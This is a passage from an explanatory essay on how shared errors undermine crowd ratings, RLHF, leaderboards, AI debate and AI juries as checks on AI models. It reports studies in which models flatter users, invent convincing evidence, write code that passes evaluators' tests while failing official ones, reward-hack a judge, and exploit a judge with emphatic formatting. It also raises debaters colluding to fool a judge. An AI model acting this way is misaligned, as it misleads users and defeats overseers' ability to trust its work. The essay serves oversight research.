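| None | 78 | 22 |
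| One | 63 | 37 |
| Two | 48 | 52 |
| All three | 33 | 67 |

The crowd still gets the answer right when one chatbot is wrong, but usually gets it wrong when two are, even though most of its members did their own work. If each chatbot is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong on about 10 percent of questions. If they are always wrong on the same questions, the figure is 20 percent. The crowd would also have been wrong on about 20 percent of questions if all 45 raters had used the same chatbot, so spreading them over three chatbots helps only to the extent that the chatbots make different errors.

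Sometimes the organizer replaces the raters altogether with a model. Developers now often use one model to judge another's answers, but these judges have faults of their own. Yang and colleagues found that swapping the order of two answers changed the verdict in 32 percent of cases for their smallest judge and in 12 to 15 percent for the MiniMax models. Marcoccia and colleagues had planned to use GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to check which participants' responses amounted to "I don't know". Both models were unreliable at this, so the researchers relied on two human coders.

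At the correlations Yang and colleagues measured, a hundred votes from one MiniMax judge would provide about as much information as 1.5 independent votes. If a company filled eighty places on a panel of a hundred with a model that nearly always repeated its own verdict, the twenty people on the panel could almost never outvote it.

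## Training a model on the crowd's verdicts

Even a crowd of real people who judge independently can stop working as a check if a developer trains a model on their approval. The raters may be as careful as before, but the training shifts the answers they see toward whatever they tend to approve.

### From ratings to a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, a second AI model that predicts these choices by giving every answer a score r. In the common Bradley-Terry version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer z is

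1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y))).

Finally, the developer trains the AI to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behavior. In the ideal result described in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the answer's score, and β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores.

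The reward model combines the judgments of many raters. Even if only one person rates each pair of answers, the model learns from thousands of ratings of similar pairs, so the quirks of individual raters mostly cancel out. But a habit that many raters share, such as trusting precise figures, recurs throughout the data and affects the model's scores.

Suppose a model can answer a medical question with either a plain, true statement that the evidence is mixed or an appealing but false claim of an exact success rate. Each rater, judging independently, prefers the false answer with probability 0.55. Adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, as it does in any crowd whose members are more often wrong than right. A majority of 101 raters prefers the false answer 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 prefers it 99.9 percent of the time. A large set of ratings measures very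 accurately what people prefer, which here is the false answer.

The score that fits these preferences puts the false answer ahead by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If the model gave the false answer 20 percent of the time before training, it gives it more often as the pressure rises:

| Training pressure β | Share of false answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

Almost half the raters prefer the true answer, but the model rarely gives it. If 55 percent had preferred the true answer, the same training would have cut the share of false answers to less than half a percent. Training on approval therefore magnifies the majority's preference, so a small difference in the raters' preferences determines whether the model gives mostly true or mostly false answers.

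### When the reward favors agreement

Shapira and colleagues apply this reasoning to sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. They prove that training makes a model more sycophantic exactly when agreeing answers are positively correlated with exp(βr) among the answers the untrained model would give. Under light training pressure, this condition holds when agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

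Raters may prefer the answer that agrees with a false belief in most comparisons, yet the average score can still favor correction if those preferences are narrow and raters overwhelmingly reject agreement in a few cases. The result also depends on the starting model, because light training has very little to amplify if the model almost never agrees with false beliefs.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

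They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement and more truthful on the others. Because the scores came from reward models, the experiment doesn't establish how much of the tilt toward agreement came from errors that human raters share.

### An experiment on fooled evaluators

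*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test with real people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right, and could consult the story. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check a program the model had written, and could run their own tests on it.

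The researchers trained the story model with two rewards. The "task-specific" reward imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the "general" reward imitated visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena, a public chatbot ranking. They had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which resembled how the students checked code.

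| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Evaluators who made more errors after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. The last row matters most for pooling, because it shows that the result didn't come from a few gullible evaluators. If all wrong outputs were equally hard to spot and people erred independently, a majority vote of 101 people would have accepted about 3 percent of the wrong story answers before task-specific training and nearly all of them afterwards. For wrong programs, the share accepted would have risen from almost zero to about a third.

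Wen and colleagues also looked at how the trained models fooled people. The story model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 percent of the official tests but failed the first one the evaluator wrote.

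### A failed replication

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work but found serious faults in the training, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The original code cut each story to 482 tokens (short pieces of text), although the stories averaged about 5,000. In 86 to 88 percent of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward model wasn't given any of the story, so it couldn't check whether an answer was right.

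Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, giving both models the full story and using a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. It didn't fall as the reward rose, though, so the original result probably depended partly on the older model too.

The critics didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. The original evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the experiment is now weak evidence that a well-run version of RLHF would have this effect. The programming result is weakened less, because the cuts affected only about a third of the problems, but nobody has rerun it with the fault fixed. The original researchers told their critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check everything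 either.

That defense is partly convincing for pooled lay judgment. If a model can find the correct answer and the reward can detect it, being right is a good way to win approval. Otherwise, the model can raise its score only by sounding right, and much the same is true when a crowd rates answers it can't check. Wen and colleagues' own comparison fits this explanation, since the models they trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often.

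*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF raised ratings while making content worse. Training increased the share of answers with a perfect evaluator rating by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent. In a simulated marketplace, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. This finding is related to the test with human evaluators but does not replicate it.

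### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from a product's users has misled people in practice. The clearest public case is OpenAI's update of April 24 and 25, 2025, to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

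The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can also favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings were probably only part of the cause, since other changes, including how the model used its memory of earlier chats, may have contributed.

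OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response than to the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, so the company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

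The user trial was a poor check on training with user ratings, because both measured whether people liked the answers. If users share a weakness for agreement, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the trial then registers this as an improvement. A larger trial would only have measured more precisely how much users liked the model. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

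OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. That policy would let a few experts overrule a crowd, which makes sense if the experts have noticed something the crowd's votes don't measure.

### Votes that reward style

Public chatbot rankings offer much larger samples of what people reward. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, tried to separate style from substance. Its ranking already estimated each model's strength from the votes, and the new version also estimated how much the votes depended on differences between responses in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases.

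Length mattered most by far, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit increase in the length measure raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50 to about 56 percent. The correction moved Grok-2-mini from sixth place to eighteenth and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth, while the top model stayed first.

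A later analysis, Arena's *Sentiment Control*, added emojis and emotional tone to the factors it corrected for. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Correcting for tone and style lowered the rank of several models, including an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site said Meta had customized that version "to optimize for human preference". This makes it an example of a developer tuning a model to win votes, although the statement doesn't describe how Meta did it.

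None of this proves that voters were wrong, since a longer answer may contain more useful information and a cheerful tone may suit a casual question. LMSYS points out that its analysis is observational and can't rule out such explanations. Stronger evidence comes from *Style Over Substance* (2025), where evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Asking crowd workers to rate accuracy separately from other qualities didn't significantly improve their evaluations.

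Voters' attention to sources varies. In *Search Arena*, citations that supported a claim raised an answer's appeal by 0.29 on the model's scale, and irrelevant ones by 0.27. Voters in *SciArena* (2025), which compares answers to questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred citations that matched the claims. Length also affected their votes much less (0.141, compared with 0.33 in *Search Arena*). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people marked answers down when in-text citations didn't match the reference list. Crowds can evidently notice bad citations in some settings, perhaps because people asking about research are more inclined to look at them.

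Style correction removes only effects that someone has thought to measure. After correcting for length and formatting, analysts found that tone also affected votes. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reported two more biases in a new set of votes, toward the answer on the left and toward models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. When a false answer wins votes through a plausible but mistaken argument, there is no comparable feature to count, so style correction can't remove the effect.

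Correcting a ranking also has no effect on a model whose developer trains on the uncorrected votes. Reward models can pick up such preferences from very little data. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biasing less than 1 percent of the training data was enough to make a reward model significantly biased.

The site, now called Arena, added rankings by factual accuracy to its vote-based rankings in July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). Later that month it began ranking models with reward models built from millions of users' votes. Those automated rankings will reflect the voters' shared preferences unless Arena corrects for them.

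### Errors on a small fraction of questions

One way to reason about shared human error is to assume that it is rare. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025), writing for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, considers the case where people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but no one knows which ones. He proposes a form of debate between two AIs in which one may overwrite up to that fraction of the human answers. The other AI can then win only with an argument that would survive any set of human errors of that size.

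The fraction of questions people get wrong depends on which questions they are asked. People might be wrong on 1 percent of the questions they normally receive, but AIs trained to win may concentrate on unusual questions that fall mostly within that 1 percent. Even if the AIs ask no question more than 50 times as often as it normally comes up, the human error rate on their questions could be as high as 50 × 1 percent, or 50 percent.

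The same problem arises when a crowd rates a model's answers, because the model writes the answers and so determines which questions the raters face.

As Irving notes, developers can always observe what questions their trained models ask, even though they may not know exactly what people normally ask. They can therefore test people on a sample of the models' questions.

The researcher Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, asked how anyone could measure ε when many important questions have no known answers to compare people's answers with. He also worried that a claim might depend on human answers to such a tiny fraction of all questions that an opponent could overwrite every one of those answers while staying within the limit.

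Irving replied to the first point with two suggestions. For some questions, teams with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers, which provides some information about ε if developers also know the relevant set of questions, though he acknowledged that this set is hard to know. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. He said this second option "isn't amazing".

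The first suggestion is effectively an audit, and it works where extra effort produces better answers. The second measures how much human error a useful system can tolerate. It provides no evidence that people's errors stay below that level, so a developer who relied on it could build a system that works well but is unsafe.

### Where the remaining mistakes collect

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) extend this worry to AI systems that do safety research. They argue that training on human feedback leaves mistakes concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future model's safety. On such tasks, a reviewer's approval doesn't show that the work is correct.

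This can be dangerous. Suppose a model makes 80 obvious and 20 subtle mistakes in every thousand answers, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious ones and 10 percent of the subtle ones.

| Per thousand answers | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Share caught | Number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74% | 26 |
| Training removes obvious mistakes | 8 | 20 | 33% | 19 |
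| Training also adds subtle ones | 8 | 60 | 19% | 55 |

In the second row, the reviewers catch a much smaller share of mistakes, but the public is better off because fewer get through. The third row is dangerous because more than twice as many mistakes get past the reviewers as before training, even though the model makes fewer in total. A developer who counted only the mistakes that reviewers reported would see the count fall from 74 to about 13 and conclude that training had worked.

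Whether training produces the second or third outcome depends on whether subtle falsehoods earn more approval than the true answers they replace. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect trouble, including that AI systems make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes and produce more work than people can review carefully. They acknowledge that many errors are still fairly easy to catch. Their paper is an argument about future systems and doesn't measure how often reviewers miss errors.

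### Fresh raters, audits and verified answers

Developers can collect new ratings as the model changes. This works well against mistakes in the reward model that people don't share. If the model learns to repeat a phrase that happens to raise its predicted score, raters will dislike the result, and their new ratings will correct the prediction.

New raters help less when they have the same weaknesses as the old ones. Wen's trained story models fooled their evaluators, even though those people hadn't supplied the ratings behind the reward. Raters who differ from the original ones in some relevant way should help more. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, for instance, that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts makes models more sycophantic than training on ratings from others, because prompt writers may reward answers that repeat their own mistakes. Outside raters wouldn't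 be judging answers to their own prompts, but they could still reward misconceptions they share with the prompt writers. Nobody appears to have tested this yet.

If developers know which shared error to look for, they can also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreeing answers that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the medical example, an equivalent penalty of 0.20 on the false answer would cancel its advantage and return its share of the model's answers to 20 percent. The method works only if developers can reliably detect the bad answers, and a model trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit the faults.

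An audit can find errors that nobody named in advance. The developer takes a random sample of the trained model's answers, has better-informed people check them slowly, and compares their conclusions with the crowd's votes. The most useful figure is the share of wrong answers that the crowd approves, measured before training and again at intervals. In Wen's experiment this share rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, and an audit of 200 wrong answers at each stage would usually detect a change of that size. The sample has to come from the current model, because its earlier answers don't show what it has since learned.

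A developer can mix questions with known answers into the training and reward correct answers to them regardless of what raters prefer, so that a general habit of sounding right earns less reward. But a model could learn to be accurate on the kinds of questions that have verified answers and persuasive on the rest. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying tasks that experts can check but laypeople can't, so that researchers know the truth while testing different ways of helping lay judges. Such tests could measure how much training has reduced the accuracy of a lay crowd's verdicts, though they are less informative about questions on which experts also make systematic mistakes.

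## Opposing arguments and panels of judges

When a crowd errs because its members have all heard the same one-sided case, the natural remedy is to let them hear the other side. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one AI.

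Debate doesn't make judges independent, because they all read the same transcript, just as everyone in Dietrich and List's jury sees the same evidence. But in a debate, an opponent has a reason to bring up whatever the first AI left out, while a consultant decides alone what to include. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments with human consultants, judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

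An AI defending the false note about Boston Common, for instance, would emphasize its three reputable links. An opponent could reply that none of them gives the date of the footage, which any reader can confirm by opening them. The seventy readers who trusted any note with three links would then all have the same reason to doubt that three links make a note reliable. Debate can therefore reduce an error that many judges share, but it can also create one if the opponent persuades them all to reject a true answer.

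### COVID-19 claims with one adviser or two

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half skeptical ones. Participants answered, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again. The consultant argued for the right answer about half the time. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy.

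The small average change under consultancy hides two large ones, which we can calculate from the paper's breakdown:

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 63% | 70% |

Nobody pooled these answers, but the second row shows the kind of shared persuasion that makes a majority vote fail. If all the claims were equally hard and people erred independently, a majority of 101 judges would be right less than 1 percent of the time after hearing only a misleading consultant, and almost always right after a debate. Real claims vary in difficulty, so most judges would still be wrong about some of them after a debate.

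Judges with mainstream views were easier to mislead than the skeptics. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, 39.5 percent kept it, compared with 60.9 percent of the skeptics. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for the mainstream group and 4.7 points for the skeptics, though chance could explain the skeptics' result.

### An experiment on ten unfamiliar topics

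Many people already have firm opinions about COVID-19. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life and exascale computing. They wrote ten pairs of opposing statements on each topic. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights and so constrained an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up because the idea wasn't viable.

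The analysis covers 507 participants. About half held a correct general belief about their topic (for example, that supersonic aircraft exist), and the rest held a mistaken one. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers told participants not to look anything up.

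| | People | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 | 57 |

Consultancy raised confidence the most but didn't improve accuracy. The final question in the third row was about a different claim on the same topic, to test whether people had learned something more general. The gain there was small enough to be due to chance.

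Debate mostly changed the minds of people who had been wrong, whereas consultancy led people to the wrong answer about as often as to the right one. After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one. After a consultancy, 16 of the 39 who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and 18 of the 41 who had been right switched to the wrong one.

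Debate is still well short of a reliable check on this evidence. The 92 judges were 57.6 percent accurate after the debate, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so they may have done no better than guessing. They also happened to start 10 points below the consultancy group, which left them more room to improve, and chance could explain the 9-point gap between the two groups' final scores. The answer key is also weak because the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no subject experts checked them. One general belief they labeled true, that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, is at least debatable.

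### What voting added

Carro and colleagues sorted participants from three of their experiments into 72 artificial groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate, and recalculated the results as votes. The majority was right in 31 groups (43.1 percent) before the debate and in 45 groups (62.5 percent) afterwards. Weighting votes by each person's stated confidence raised both figures by only two groups, to 33 (45.8 percent) and 47 (65.3 percent).

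Most of the improvement came from the debate. Across the three experiments that supplied the voters, about 48.5 percent of individuals were right before the debate and 58.6 percent were right afterwards. Three independent judges who are each right 58.6 percent of the time have a correct majority 62.8 percent of the time, almost exactly what the researchers found. Voting added only about 4 points, as we would expect from such small groups. Before the debate, a larger crowd would have done worse than a smaller one because individuals were right less than half the time, but after the debate it should do better. If each judge had a 58.6 percent chance of being right on every claim, a majority of 101 independent judges would be right about 96 percent of the time.

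Pooling almost certainly doesn't work equally well for every group. After the debate, groups in which most members started with the correct general belief reached the right verdict 83.3 percent of the time. Groups in which most members started with the mistaken belief did so only 41.7 percent of the time, up from 19.4 percent before the debate. The debate weakened the shared misconception, but usually not enough to change the verdict.

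The overall figure of 62.5 percent therefore depends on the researchers' even mixture of the two kinds of group. In the single-judge debates, people with the correct general belief were 70.2 percent accurate, and people with the mistaken one were 44.4 percent accurate. By the tipping-point formula, the majority vote of a large panel would still be wrong if more than about 78 percent of the judges started out mistaken. Popular misconceptions can easily be that common, and training a model on approval can reward it for using them.

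Discussing the debate did not clearly improve people's accuracy. In one experiment, 127 people talked in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy fell from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, 105 people each discussed the question with two AIs assigned to opposite sides. Their accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, though the increase could be due to chance.

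### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also ran panels of three and seven AI judges. Because the models could already answer many of the questions correctly, the researchers instructed some judges to hold the correct general belief and others the mistaken one. "Identical" panels used only Claude Sonnet 4. For "diverse" panels, the researchers mixed models from three companies and gave them different demographic personas.

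| Panel and procedure | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, majority vote | 53.8% | 56.3% |
| Identical, confidence-weighted vote | 55.3% | 62.1% |
| Identical, discussion | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Diverse, discussion | 63.1% | 64.3% |

None of the differences between panels of three and seven judges was statistically significant. This is less surprising given the design, in which one side outnumbered the other by a single judge in every panel and half the panels had a mistaken majority. The judges mostly kept the beliefs they had been given, so about half of all majority votes were bound to be wrong at either panel size. The experiment shows that adding judges doesn't remove an error they share, but it doesn't test what happens when the added judges make different errors.

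*SLMJury* (2026) tested AI juries without assigning them beliefs and found almost as little benefit. Its best three-judge jury was right 89.61 percent of the time, compared with 89.55 percent for the best single judge. The gain was small because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes.

Discussion in the identical panels mainly produced conformity. In panels of three, 25.1 percent of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2 percent of judges in the majority. When the researchers required a consensus, the figures were 53.8 and 5.1 percent. Lone dissenters who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong (25.8 versus 17.7 percent), even though the dissenters who were right had been more confident.

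This pattern reversed in diverse panels. With seven judges, 27.8 percent of those in a mistaken minority switched to the right answer, and only 11.1 percent of those in a correct minority gave it up. Discussion raised the accuracy of these panels from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The researchers varied the models and the personas together, so they can't tell which helped. They also didn't test voting in diverse panels, which would have been the closest parallel to pooling the votes of a varied human crowd.

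### When the adviser is usually right

Consultancy performs poorly in these experiments partly because the consultant is wrong half the time. Based on the COVID-19 figures, a consultant that was right more than about 70 percent of the time would have left the average judge more accurate than the debate did. Many current models are right far more often than that on ordinary questions, so it is hard for a judge to do better than deferring to them.

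Recchia and colleagues tested oversight under this more realistic condition. In their first study, 192 people answered hard questions on which GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time. They knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. Half of them read its arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it. Reading the arguments improved their accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but not their overall accuracy.

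Those two findings are compatible because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. If arguments for both sides raised accuracy by 9 points on that quarter but lowered it by 3 points on the rest because people doubted the model more, average accuracy would stay the same. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Someone worried about persuasive falsehoods would probably accept that trade.

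In the second study, participants researched GPT-4's answers online, some with guidance from the model on how to check its claims. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong.

The team also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They argue that many participants probably answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy works while people know things the model doesn't, but it provides no real oversight once the model knows more than they do, however many people take part. Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple protocols they tested, and neither study included a full debate.

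### Is truth easier to defend?

Debate depends on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. If falsehoods were as easy to defend as the truth, an opponent would add noise, and two skilled debaters would leave judges guessing. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a mathematical framework for studying whether and when debate favors the truth.

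The human experiments provide some support, since far more people moved toward the truth than away from it. The AI judges provide less, because the debates seem to have strengthened whatever they already believed. After a debate, accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 percent among instances of Claude Sonnet 4 with the correct belief, but fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent among those with the mistaken belief. These judges may have been obeying the instruction to hold a belief, so the result isn't clear evidence that falsehood is persuasive.

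The debaters' training may also favor the truth. Carro and colleagues note that developers train these models to be truthful, and the researchers had to instruct the debaters to keep to their assigned positions so that the two sides wouldn't drift toward agreement. If a debater argues weakly for falsehoods, the truth looks easier to defend than it is. A model trained only to win might argue for falsehoods more effectively.

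Truth probably has its greatest advantage when the opponent can point to something the judge can check. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic problems, with the stronger model arguing and the weaker one judging. Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairs, by 14 to 16 points on a score that weights right and wrong answers equally. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

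In one case, a program was supposed to detect when a certain kind of tree was impossible to build, but its test was too weak. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic supplied an input with three nodes and a required total of 3, which is impossible because the smallest possible total is 5. The judge then rejected the program after working through this one counterexample, without having to solve the whole problem.

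In one failed debate, the critic pointed out that a program gave the wrong result for an input of zero. The judge accepted the program anyway, claiming it had a special rule for zero, which it didn't. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge verifies its claims. The critic's first message provided nearly all the benefit, and later rebuttals changed hardly any verdicts. If human crowds behave the same way, a single checkable objection attached to an AI's answer might be enough. That would suit volunteers better than the COVID-19 sessions, which took about 11 minutes each.

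### Juries for judges who can be exploited

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata (2026) consider juries as a remedy for judge hacking, which means exploiting a judge's predictable mistakes. In a recursive debate, AIs break a large question into smaller and smaller claims until they reach one that a judge can decide. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and a diverse jury might reduce the risk because its members are less likely to share the same errors.

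A debater can exploit a panel of judges by steering the argument toward claims people misjudge, a weakness Irving analyzed by assuming that a small fraction of human answers are wrong. Suppose the debater can choose among 1,000 claims, and any one juror would be wrong about 200 of them. If jurors' errors are independent, only about 12 of the claims would mislead the majority of an eleven-person jury, and almost certainly none would mislead the majority of a jury of 101. But if ten of the claims fool nearly everyone, the debater can use any one of them against a jury of any size.

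Voudouris and colleagues therefore think it is crucial to know how a jury performs on the worst claims an adversary could reach. The experiments by Carro and colleagues don't measure this, because the debaters argued for assigned statements and couldn't look for ones they could use to exploit the judges. Voudouris and colleagues also leave open how to count jurors' confidence, whether jurors should discuss the case, and whether juries should mix people and AIs.

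### An opponent during training

A debate opponent could also help before a model reaches the public. In the earlier medical example, 55 percent of raters preferred the false answer. If an opponent's criticism changed the minds of one in ten of those raters, support for that answer would fall to 49.5 percent, and training on the votes would begin to favor the true one. This works only if criticism reduces support for false answers more than for true ones.

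Google DeepMind tested a version of this with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly. A model called Alice solved competition mathematics problems. The judge read only Alice's solution in the ordinary setup, while in the debate setup a second model called Bob criticized the solution before the judge evaluated it. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could compare the judge's approval with Alice's real accuracy.

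Without Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked early and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. Her accuracy reached a higher peak when Bob was included, and it stayed there. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, two of the researchers, report that debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the best accuracy achieved by training on the judge's scores alone and the best achieved by training on the correct answers.

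Bob learned to exploit the judge too. His criticisms pointed out real mistakes, but they also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution had a catastrophic flaw. In preliminary runs that didn't limit the length of Bob's visible criticism, Alice's accuracy collapsed. The paper concludes that debate training leads to hacking the judge by default unless developers restrict the debaters. It also finds that pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots was much easier to learn than persuading the judge of a true solution after Alice had given a flawed one.

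The experiment doesn't show that an opponent would protect human raters, who may react differently to capital letters and can't check competition mathematics quickly. But an opponent addresses the problem of training on approval more directly than adding raters does, because it can look for flaws in whatever new answers the model learns to give.

### When both debaters miss the same thing

An opposing AI can't correct an error the judges share if it makes the same error itself. Suppose two AIs debate whether a drug trial's results apply to elderly patients, and neither notices that the trial never took place. Because both sides treat the trial as real, the judges may be even more likely to believe in it than if a single AI had cited it.

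The two debaters may well share blind spots, because they are often copies of one model, as in the experiments by Rahman, Carro, Elasky and their colleagues. If a model gives wrong answers 20 percent of the time and a critic overlooks a fifth of those errors, 4 percent of all answers are wrong and go unchallenged. If the critic overlooks 70 percent of the errors because it has the same blind spots, that share rises to 14 percent. Assigning the debaters opposite sides helps when one of the two answers is right, because one AI then has to defend it, however badly, but it doesn't help when both answers rest on the same mistake.

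Having the AIs settle their disagreements together instead of competing has the same limit, because they have nothing to settle when they agree on a mistake. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) nonetheless reports that judges' accuracy improved by 12.9 percent on average with this method.

UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats debate as one part of a larger argument. That argument also requires good human input, guarantees that the models explore possible answers thoroughly during training, and a solution to obfuscated arguments, which are so complicated that even an honest opponent can't locate the flaw. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that both AIs must be trying to win, since two misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge.

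A critic from another company may have different blind spots, but Spiro compared models from three companies and found that their errors were strongly correlated. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic on a sample of answers already labelled right or wrong, to see whether it detects errors the judge would miss. This test can't reveal mistakes that the people who labelled the sample also made.

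## Ways of collecting and combining votes that limit shared error

An opposing AI changes what the judges read. The organizer of a vote can also change when people vote, which of them see the AI's output, and how the ballots are counted. These measures take fewer resources than training a second model, but each guards against a particular kind of error, and some make other kinds worse.

### Recording votes before the AI's advice

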